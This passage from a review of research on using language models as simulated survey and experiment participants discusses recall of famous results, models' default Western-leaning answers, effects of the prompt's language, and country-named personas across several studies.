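Recall is a particular problem for comparisons between cultures because the best-known result is usually Western. Suppose an effect is *d* = 0.6 in American samples and 0.2 in Egypt, and a model answering as Egyptians shows 0.6. A researcher who has only the American study to compare it with would count this as a successful replication, and might conclude that the effect holds in Egypt. To detect recall, researchers can change a famous experiment so that a model repeating the known result would answer differently from one responding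 to the new situation.

### Naming the experiment and changing its content

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs each experiment in four versions, which vary whether the experiment's name appears in the prompt and whether the content is textbook or invented. The invented content for Asch's task uses strings of symbols instead of lines. Bose ran each version without a persona, with a warm persona who values group harmony, and with a sceptical persona who is comfortable disagreeing with others.

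The released data contain 41,904 answers across seven experiments. Three models took the conformity test, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took the others. Four of the effects allow a direct comparison with people:

- **Conformity** is the share of trials in which the model follows a unanimous wrong majority.
- **Anchoring** is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate. A score of 0 means the number has no influence, and 1 means the estimate moves as far as the number does.
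- **Framing** is a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The score is the share choosing the certain option when the prompt describes gains, minus the share choosing it when the prompt describes losses.
- **Sunk cost** is the extra willingness to continue a failing project after spending money on it.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. The human figures come from earlier studies of people.

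| Effect | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Conformity and framing appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity task, the model sometimes wrote down the correct length before going along with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. The effect fell by about half with invented content, so it seems to have depended partly on the familiar material. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, almost never conformed in any of the four versions.

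The framing effect was larger with invented content, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were repeating the textbook result. The model may instead have learned a general rule that framing experiments produce a difference between gains and losses. Bose tested framing with only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so the increase could also come from differences between the two stories.

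A useful test that Bose has not yet run would be to mislabel the task, for instance by calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. A model that conformed under any psychological label would be reacting to being told it was in an experiment, while one that conformed only under the right label would be using what it knew about Asch or treating the word "conformity" as an instruction.

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to anchoring, which depended on whether the model knew the answer to the question. The model had learned the general-knowledge facts in the textbook version, so the earlier number did not influence it. People usually know enough to make a rough guess, and the number partly sways them. The model's recall is also contamination, although it recalled the answers to the questions rather than the result of the experiment. When the question was about an invented quantity,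 the earlier number was the only information available, and relying on it was arguably sensible. Bose did not give the invented questions to people, who might have relied on the number just as heavily.

The sunk cost result shows that a model does not reproduce every effect that its training text describes. The sunk cost effect is famous, but naming it did not make it appear. However, the materials stated that the project had poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective, which made the sensible choice very easy to identify.

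### When the persona produces the effect

The personas greatly changed some of these results. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the persona who values harmony raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46%. With invented content, conformity under this persona was only 4%, as we would expect if the model was recalling Asch's experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, the same persona produced 97% conformity with the textbook version and 86% with the invented one. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. It also reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, from 0.62 to −0.32 in the named textbook version.

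Bose warns that the personas partly describe the behaviour being measured, so the models may have just followed an instruction. The same could happen in a comparison between cultures. People conform more in collectivist countries, and a researcher might describe a participant from one of them as someone who values group harmony. The model would then conform more, matching the human finding even if it had learned nothing about that country.

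A persona can also hide an effect. In an experiment on reciprocity, another player asked the model for something costly, in some cases after doing it a favour. The agreeable persona always complied and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not there had been a favour. Without a persona, the favour increased compliance in one version and reduced it in another, so Bose left this experiment out of the main results.

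Bose also excluded the test of false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choice. The "others" were further runs of the same model, which nearly all chose alike. If 95% of runs choose one option and the model estimates 80%, it appears to underestimate agreement by 15 points. Across versions, the model underestimated agreement by 4 to 19 points, but only because a single model is a poor substitute for a varied population. A fair test would compare the estimates with the choices of an outside group.

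In the last experiment, the model divided points between members of its own group and another group. People favour their own group even when the groups are based on almost nothing, such as a shared preference for the painter Klee over Kandinsky. Without a persona, the model refused to divide the points 14% of the time in the textbook version when the prompt did not name the experiment, and 24% when it did. With either persona, it never refused more than 5% of the time.

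The remaining answers showed modest favouritism in the named versions, but refusals had removed different numbers of answers from each condition, so the scores are hard to compare. Bose nearly missed this because the software at first recorded refusals as formatting errors. A comparison between countries could have the same problem if a model refused more often when answering as people from one country.

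### Changing the rules so that the known result no longer pays

Another way to detect recall is to change what each choice earns. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,115 runs. The benchmark is called SILICA, and it includes five kinds of game:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate over ten rounds. In any single round, each earns more by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate.
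- The public goods game runs with and without punishment.
- The bargaining games include the ultimatum and dictator games.
- In the 11–20 game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the other player.
- In the naming game, 24 players meet in random pairs and each proposes a name from a list of ten, until nearly everyone settles on the same one.

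Bin Tareaf first compared the models with published human results under the normal rules. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data first contributed close to half their points, as people did. By the last round, none was close to the human figure. The early match is weak evidence that the models resemble people, since half is an obvious amount to give. In the ultimatum game, only one of the twelve models matched people's average offer. The human results came mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel, so even a perfect match would show only that a model behaves like those players.

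SILICA also measures how much behaviour changes when the prompt is altered but the rules stay the same. Changes to content, such as a selfish persona or moral language, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to layout or order did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those shifts were large. In one model, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points. This complicates any test for recall, because a model may answer an altered experiment differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Researchers therefore need to know how much its answers vary after superficial changes to the prompt.

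The ultimatum game is the clearest test of recall. The proposer divides 100 points, and under the altered rules a responder who rejects the offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should therefore reject an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. In ordinary ultimatum games, people tend to reject offers below about 30 and accept higher ones, so a model that repeats this pattern would accept 37.

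| Offer | Best response under normal rules | Best response when rejection pays 40 | Familiar human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 37 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 45 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 points can distinguish the two explanations. At first, each of the nine models Bin Tareaf examined received offers from copies of itself, and seven never received one in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and found the boundary between the offers each model rejected and those it accepted.

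| Boundary when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs required | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared at about 30, the usual human boundary | 1 |
| No clear boundary | 3 |

Only one of the twelve models followed the payoffs, rejecting offers of 37 or less in more than 95% of games. It was a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning training may help a model respond to the actual rules, but one model is not enough to establish that.

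Recall best explains the behaviour of Qwen3-32B, which had no cutoff for accepting offers under the normal rules. Under the altered rules, rejecting an offer earned 40 points, and the model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Most of the other models followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that these models handle incentives badly than that they recall human results.

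Bin Tareaf compared the models' choices in the altered game with the choices that would earn the most points, not with the choices of people playing by the same rules. People might not always choose the option worth the most points either, but probably few would accept 37, since refusing would earn them more and let them reject an unequal split.

Some models also showed signs of recall in the prisoner's dilemma. People often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation always earned more than defection. Qwen3-32B then always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested defected in some final rounds under these payoffs.

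Asking a model whether it knows the experiment does not seem to reveal whether it is recalling the published result. Bin Tareaf asked models this in separate sessions, and their answers did not predict any of their behaviour in the games. A model could still be influenced by what it has learned about an experiment it fails to name.

Models' responses to the order of a list can look like recall of a published result. In the naming game, several models agreed on a name immediately because every player saw the same list in the same order and chose the first name. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each player, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

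All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The leading models of late 2026 may respond much better to altered payoffs, but they were also trained on more text about these games.

### Experiments that the model could not have read about

The best evidence against recall comes from experiments whose results were not yet public. In a 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions correlated more closely with the real effects in unpublished studies (0.90) than across all the studies (0.85).

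Recall of individual studies cannot explain this accuracy, but GPT-4 could still have learned from similar experiments. A new test of a vaccine message, for example, may resemble many older ones. A model that had learned which kinds of message usually persuade Americans could predict the outcome fairly well, in much the same way as human experts do.

This kind of learning makes a model useful for new American experiments. But all the participants were American, so the result cannot show whether the model would predict the American effect for every country. It is also little evidence about famous experiments such as Asch's, which are easier for a model to recall because they appear in far more text than an ordinary survey experiment.

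Newer models are harder to check in this way. Miller (2025) reports Hewitt's explanation in *Social Science Moves In Silico* that the training text of these models includes more recent studies and that some of the models can search the web. A fair test may therefore need an archive of studies that have never been online.

Even when a model is not recalling results, its answers may carry no information about how countries differ. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate, for 125 countries, what share of their compatriots people believed would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The true figures came from a survey published in 2024.

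Powdthavee and Geiger checked for recall in several ways. They swapped the countries' names while leaving the other facts in the prompt unchanged. This should have made a model that relied on remembered figures less accurate, but accuracy hardly changed. Asking the models directly for the published figures did not improve accuracy either, and two models trained before the survey appeared did at least as well as later versions of the same models. One possible reason the models did not seem to rely on recall is that the survey's website shows each country's figure only when a visitor selects it, so the numbers may rarely appear as plain text.

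The models had not memorised the survey, but when the prompt gave only a country's name, their estimates had almost no correlation with the real differences between countries. The estimates improved substantially only when the prompt also included the share of people in that country who were actually willing to contribute. Ruling out recall therefore does not show that a model knows how people in different countries respond. The survey measured levels of willingness rather than psychological effects, but the same would be true of effects.

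### Testing for recall across cultures

Neither Bose nor Bin Tareaf asked models to answer as people from different countries. To do that while controlling for recall, researchers could write a new version of a well-known experiment and run both versions on people in several societies. They would keep the human results offline until the models had answered. For an effect that differs between countries, different kinds of learning would produce different patterns:

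| What the model has mainly learned | Textbook version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The published American result | American effect in every country | Weak effect, or none |
| How Americans usually respond | American effect in every country | American effect in every country |
| A published difference between countries | The published difference | Little or no difference |
| How people in each country respond | Differences that match the human data | Differences that match the human data |

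Human participants also need to take the new version, because changing the materials can change the effect in people. An invented story about a workplace might be familiar to participants in Chicago and strange to villagers in Fiji. If the new version produced a weaker simulated effect for Fiji than the original did, we could not tell without human data whether the model was no longer recalling the published result or had correctly predicted the villagers' response.

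The unpublished data must also include an effect that differs between the societies. Otherwise, a model that had learned only how Americans respond would pass. The prompts should leave out the experiment's name, and the personas should not mention the trait thought to cause the difference. Models must not have web access during the test.

Once researchers publish their results from a dataset of this kind, later models may learn those results in training, so any test of those models will need new data.

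## Whose answers models give when no country is named

Many of the simulations described so far did not specify the participant's country. If a model answers like an American by default, a researcher who leaves out the country has in effect recruited an American sample. To find out what the default is, researchers have given models questionnaires that people in dozens of countries had already filled in, and compared the answers. These comparisons measure how similar the answers are, not whether models reproduce psychological effects.

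### Resemblance and cultural distance

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) had already described an American slant in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued more specifically that models resemble WEIRD people. They asked GPT each World Values Survey question 1,000 times through OpenAI's programming interface, which gave them about as many answers as a national sample provides. They then compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the 262 variables that remained after they cleaned the data.

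Across all variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, then to those from a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The paper's most quoted figure, a correlation of −0.70, comes from two steps:

1. For each nation, Atari and colleagues list people's average answer to every question, list GPT's average answers beside them, and correlate the two lists. This gives one similarity score per nation.
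2. They then correlate the similarity scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations.

The similarity score measures whether GPT gives high answers to the same questions as people do, and ignores a constant gap between them. Suppose there are only three questions, and GPT's average answers are 3, 5 and 8. If people in one country answer 2, 4 and 7, the score is a perfect 1, although they are a point lower on every question. If people in another country answer 8, 5 and 3, the score is −0.97.

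The correlation of −0.70 means that similarity to GPT tends to fall as cultural distance from the United States grows. It doesn't measure how similar GPT is to Americans, because it would be the same whether the similarity scores fell from 0.9 near the United States to 0.5 far away, or from 0.5 to 0.1.

It is also unclear whether culture explains the similarity. Similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with both national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which is at least as strong as its correlation with cultural distance. Rich countries also have more people online, and Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that WEIRD people wrote most of the training text.

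Atari and colleagues condensed the survey into 20 broad dimensions, and GPT was an outlier from every human population on the third and fourth. They conclude that GPT is unlike any nation but is closest to WEIRD nations. Later papers often cite only the closeness to WEIRD nations.

### Pairing words and describing people

Atari and colleagues also used two tasks from cultural psychology. In the triad task, people see three things and choose the two that are most closely related. Given shampoo, hair and beard, someone might pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. Psychologists call the first analytic thinking and the second holistic or relational thinking. WEIRD people pair by category more often than most other people do.

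GPT answered the same 20 triads 1,100 times. Its average was closest to those of the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland among 31 human populations. Researchers interviewed the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, in person. People in all the other samples took the test on a research website, so the comparison almost entirely leaves out people without internet access.

The other task asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD people tend to give personal traits, such as "I am hard-working", while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles, such as being somebody's daughter. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways in which "an average person" might complete the sentence, and it mostly gave personal traits. This is weaker evidence that GPT responds like a WEIRD participant, because GPT was describing somebody else, while the human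 participants described themselves. It does suggest that GPT describes a WEIRD person when asked about an average one.

Each task's score measures a level of response, not the effect of changing a condition, even though both tasks look like experiments. GPT could pair words exactly as often as the Dutch do and still react differently from them when the instructions are reworded, as they were in the Many Labs 2 sorting study.

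### Answers that match no population

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, agree that models answer surveys badly, but think critics have misunderstood why. They found that a model's answers to any one question vary little and are strongly biased, and that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias. A model might answer like young city dwellers about divorce, like pensioners about work, and like no particular group about trust. If it had learned the views of one social group, its answers should resemble that group's on every topic.

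Some of the resemblance between a model's answers and a population's may have nothing to do with opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that they favoured options with certain positions and labels, such as "A". When the options were in random order, the models' answers were spread almost evenly across them. Such a model would appear to resemble whichever population was most evenly divided, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a cultural affinity.

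A model can also match a country's average on every question and still not resemble its people, because it may not reproduce how their answers to different questions are related. For example, people who consider religion very important are more likely to disapprove of abortion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for these relationships, and reports that the choice of measure can change how similar a model appears to a country.

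Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested for a WEIRD bias. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions on social values and told it to answer as an average person in an unnamed country. They used the probabilities the model assigned to each option to calculate how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries and territories.

Their measure counts how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options in order, the model always picks the second, and people divide equally between the first and second. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, an average of 0.5 steps per answer. Dividing that by the longest possible move, three steps, gives a distance of 0.17.

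The model's answers were closer to those of countries that scored higher on each of the five WEIRD traits, a pattern that purely random bias should not produce. Those traits tend to occur together, so Qi and colleagues also estimated each one's contribution with the others held constant. Only "Rich" (standardized coefficient −0.47) and, less strongly, "Western" (−0.32) remained significant. A separate analysis, in which the prompts did name the country, grouped countries by how well the model matched them on each question. The model matched Japan's region and Russia fairly well. Researchers who compare a model only with Americans and East Asians could therefore miss the countries it represents worst.

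This result counts against the strictest version of machine bias, but the two views are easier to reconcile than they first seem. Qi and colleagues averaged over 47 questions, which partly cancels random errors and can reveal a small consistent tilt toward rich countries even if the model's answer to any one question is unpredictable. The model's answers may also be far from those of even the closest-matching country. Qi and colleagues chose an old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to put nearly all the probability on one option and refused to answer more often. The low variation that Boelaert and colleagues describe was therefore less of a problem in the model tested than in the newer ones.

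### Asking in Chinese and in English

If a model draws on different texts in different languages, a researcher might be able to simulate a Chinese participant just by writing the prompt in Chinese. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested this with GPT and with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The study measured social orientation (whether a person puts individual goals or relationships first) and cognitive style (whether a person thinks more analytically or holistically).

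According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the business school's summary of the study, each model answered every measure 100 times in each language. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese. When asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT was also more likely to recommend one about "your family's future" over one about "your future" if the prompt was in Chinese. Telling the model to answer as a Chinese person shifted its English answers in the same direction as using Chinese did.

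Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, accept that Lu and colleagues observed these differences but doubt that they reflect anything stable. One of their main objections is that some tasks had very few items. Asking a model the same four items a hundred times shows accurately how it responds to those four, but a different four might give another result. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5.

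| Task | Answer expected more often in Chinese | Items used by Lu and colleagues | Items used by Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scales of social orientation | The group comes before the individual | 21 | 60 |
| Explaining behaviour | The situation caused it, not the person's character | 12 | 30 |
| Judging arguments | An intuitively appealing argument is acceptable even if the logic is faulty | 4 | 30 |
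| Predicting the future | Present circumstances will change | 4 | 30 |

Sun and Wang found no overall effect of language on any of the four tasks. GPT's answers differed by language in two of them and ERNIE's in one, while Gemini, Claude and Grok showed no significant difference in any. In a seventh task, which used pictures to measure how closely people connect themselves with others, only ERNIE's answers differed by language.

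The new test differed from the original in two ways that could have hidden an effect. First, Sun and Wang set the temperature to zero, so each model gave something close to its most likely answer. If a model gives the group-oriented answer 60% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Chinese under repeated sampling, it would give that answer in both languages at a temperature of zero, and the difference would not show. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that this choice can change a study's conclusions. Second, in the task about explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers more like Chinese ones.

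The critique therefore shows that the effect is not robust, but not that it never existed. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined to publish the critique on the grounds that it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions. Lu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran eight tasks 100 times for each combination of language and model, using GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for most tasks, and still got mixed results. One was the triad task, with items such as seagull, sky and dog. The score is the number of relational pairs (seagull and sky) minus the number of category pairs (seagull and dog), and people in East Asia usually score higher than Americans.

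| Model | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

Writing in Chinese made the American model's answers more relational, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but made the Chinese model's answers less so. These opposite shifts nearly cancel out in the averages over both models, 7.10 and 7.04. All four scores are on the relational side, whereas Atari and colleagues found that GPT paired words the way Dutch and Finnish people do. Either newer models have a different default or the result depends heavily on which triads a researcher uses.

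Hu and colleagues' eight tasks included 18 measures for which they knew how East Asians and North Americans compare. Changing the language of the prompt reproduced the human pattern on eight measures, contradicted it on seven and made no significant difference on three. For example, Americans tend to want to feel excited more than Chinese people do, while Chinese people tend to want more to feel calm. The models rated both feelings higher when prompted in English. When ERNIE answered in English, it gave the ideal of calm the top rating all 100 times. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant. That is plausible, but they did not compare versions of the models with and without that training.

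### Why a language is a poor substitute for a country

The language of the prompt can strongly affect how models answer ordinary survey questions. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 items from the World Values Survey in English and in both written forms of Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. However, this shift is useful for simulation only if it brings the model's answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

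In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions ask how justifiable actions such as divorce or accepting a bribe are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times in every language that the surveys had used. For a country with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of that country's interviews held in each language.

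The model's answers varied considerably between languages but did not preserve the moral differences between nations. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and other countries were also closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group changed little or grew slightly.

The kind of question made a large difference:

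- On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offences, the model condemned the behaviour almost completely in every language. People everywhere were more lenient.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries, although people's answers vary widely around the world.
- On political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

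The near-total condemnation of tax cheating could also hide an effect in an experiment, because a message against cheating cannot lower a rating that is already at the minimum of 1.

Some of the lost variation was unavoidable, because many countries share a language. The surveys interviewed people in Argentina, Mexico and Peru only in Spanish, so Vicario and colleagues' method gives the three countries identical answers. The model's answers for Kenya are mostly the same as its answers for Great Britain, because 86% of the Kenyan interviews were in English, as were 55% of the Nigerian ones. Improving the model's Spanish or English could not fix this, because a prompt needs to contain something other than the language to distinguish Kenyans from the British.

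### Newer models and Chinese models

Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, so their models might give Chinese answers by default. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models with the United States and China. They used psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's on the six dimensions, and counted a total of 90 or less, an average of at most 15 points per dimension, as a strong match.

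In English, without any mention of a country, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 from the United States, the closest of the six models. DeepSeek-V3.1 (76.25) and GPT-5 (76.75) came next. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in Chinese too. Dividing Luther and Brown's totals by the six models gives these averages:

| Language of the prompt | Average distance from the United States | Average distance from China |
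|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese | 145 | 191 |

Switching to Chinese moved the models' answers toward China's, but on average they were still closer to those of the United States. Exceptions included GPT-4.1, whose answers strongly matched China's in Chinese, and the older GPT-4, whose answers were closer to China's even in English.

The distances are less certain than the ranking of the prompts suggests. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, which researchers choose so that their results fall between 0 and 100. A different constant would move all the models up or down together, and could bring them closer to one country and further from the other. The comparison also covers only two countries, so DeepSeek may not resemble Americans in particular and could be even closer to Germans or Australians.

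A July 2026 test by The Economist covered many more countries and models. The magazine gave World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length. The questions place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. On a chart of the two scales, most of the models were in the same quarter as the Western democracies, but they were generally more secular and further toward self-expression than the countries there. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, also scored high for self-expression but had more traditional values than nearly all countries.

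*Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), a later article, adds that OpenAI's models were more secular than respondents in any country. It also describes a project that put 150 personal and ethical questions to 27 models. The models mentioned religion in 5% to 16% of their answers, while people surveyed for the project thought religious ideas would be relevant in 45% to 59% of cases.

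These results fit Atari and colleagues' 2023 finding that a model's answers fell outside the human range but were closest to those of WEIRD populations. A simulated participant with no stated nationality differs from most of the world in the same direction as Americans do, but on religion it may differ from Americans too, so it is not a substitute for an American participant.

The Economist's article also gives some evidence about where the default comes from. Talkie is a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and expressed great pride in being a citizen of Great Britain, so the text alone can make a large difference. The article also describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its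 language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. Waight and colleagues trace this to state-controlled media in the training text. Simulated public opinion in those languages may therefore partly reflect state-controlled media.

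## Models answering surveys as people from named countries

The obvious way to correct a model's Western default is to tell it where the participant lives. Researchers used one persona prompt for 74 countries. It specifies the person's age, sex, region, country and rating of their own cognitive skills. It then tells the model that it is taking a survey, asks it to make its own choice, and has it begin the answer with "I will". The survey question follows in a separate message.

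Asking a model to answer as someone from a named country changes its average answers, often in the right direction. But the differences between countries are usually the wrong size, and researchers disagree about whether models shrink or exaggerate them.

### What the country's name adds

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* measures how much of a persona's accuracy comes from the country's name alone. It simulates 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and two small open models. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages across questions was −0.03. Adding one sentence that named the country raised the median to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and political views, brought no consistent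 improvement.

Survey noise cannot explain much of the remaining gap, since two random halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly (0.98). The answer format caused part of the gap. When the prompt gave the scale only as numbers, the models ranked countries backwards on some questions. Naming the two ends of the scale in words stopped this.

The models' correlation of 0.52 is well above zero, but simply averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as accurately and came closer to their actual averages. This method needs good surveys from neighbouring countries, which many regions outside Europe lack.

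### Economic preferences in 74 countries

The Global Preference Survey asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries about six economic preferences: willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, willingness to return a favour, and willingness to punish unfair treatment. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeats the survey with simulated counterparts of about 70,000 of those people. The prompts were in each country's most common survey language, with sums of money in the local currency. The study used seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and also ran one of them, GPT-4o mini, entirely in English, making eight set-ups.

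A model's simulated answers can agree with the human survey within countries, across countries, or both. For patience, they agree within Kenya if the Kenyans simulated as more patient tend to be more patient in the survey, and across countries if the simulated national averages track the real ones. A model could succeed within countries and still fail across them. If young men take more risks than old women nearly everywhere, a model can use age and sex to rank people by risk-taking within each country, even if it has no information about how the countries differ.

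Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real preferences was positive in 84.6% of cases, where a case is one set-up, one preference and one country. This is a weak standard, because a correlation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.50, and guessing would make about half of the correlations positive. The cases are also far from independent, since a model that links youth with risk-taking can produce positive correlations in 74 countries from that one association. The relationship was also very weak. When a simulated preference was one unit higher, the real person's preference was only 0.09 units higher on average, and 0.02 units higher once the researchers accounted for age, sex and cognitive skills.

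The share of positive correlations was above 97% for risk-taking and patience, but only 50.7% for trust, which is what guessing would produce. The individual set-ups were not guessing, however:

| Set-up | Countries with a positive correlation for trust |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini, local languages | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, English | 36% |
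| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

In nearly four fifths of countries, the people GPT-4o simulated as more trusting were actually, if anything, less trusting. So many reversals would be very unlikely by chance if the countries were independent, so GPT-4o probably made the same error about who trusts others in many countries. GPT-4o mini was mostly right when prompted in local languages but mostly wrong when prompted in English. The average is close to 50% only because opposite errors cancel out.

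The simulations resembled real countries only to a limited extent, and less closely than they resembled real individuals. The researchers divided countries into high and low groups on 15 cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and compared the groups' preferences. The simulated difference had the same direction as the real one in 57.9% of cases, compared with 78.5% for differences by sex, age and cognitive skills. Results from different set-ups also correlated much less for cultural differences (0.30 on average) than for demographic ones (0.82). Simulating more people would not help, because the simulated country averages were already slightly more stable than the human ones.

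### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, measured the size of national differences directly. They took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and gave four models a profile of each person. The profile named the country and covered 46 characteristics, including income, health, religion and trust in institutions. The models then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

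The main comparison measures how much more or less satisfied people are than people in the United States, after adjusting for these personal characteristics. The real differences ran from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models' differences were mostly within 0.5 points of zero, or within 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are considerably more satisfied than expected from their circumstances, but the models rated these countries level with or below the United States. The models also rated Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest real scores, only modestly below average.

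Because of the adjustment, these figures cover only part of the gap between national averages. A model could reproduce the part that comes from poverty or ill health, since the profile mentions both. It mostly failed to reproduce the part that is not in the profile and requires knowledge of the country.

Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in rich ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope in both. This resembles a failure to reproduce cultural moderation, although income here is a characteristic of the respondents and not an experimental treatment.

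Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest two causes of the models' errors. One is that the training text comes mostly from rich countries with good internet access, which fits their finding that errors were larger where incomes and internet access were lower. The other is that models rely on how closely ideas are associated in language. For example, education is a common theme in writing about a good life, and the models greatly overstated its importance.

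They tested the second cause with invented facts, which no model could have learned in training. The prompt included made-up research papers reporting that one fictional experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, raises life satisfaction and that another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowers it. The researchers then asked the models to predict life satisfaction for five experiences whose descriptions fell between the two in meaning. Predictions from GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from one end to the other, and the pattern reversed when the researchers swapped the two effects in the papers. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear gradient.

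The experiment shows that three of the models extend a finding to things with similar descriptions. This may not be a mistake, because a person with no other information might reasonably do the same. The experiment also doesn't show that such associations caused the errors about Mexico or Ethiopia, since the invented facts had nothing to do with countries.

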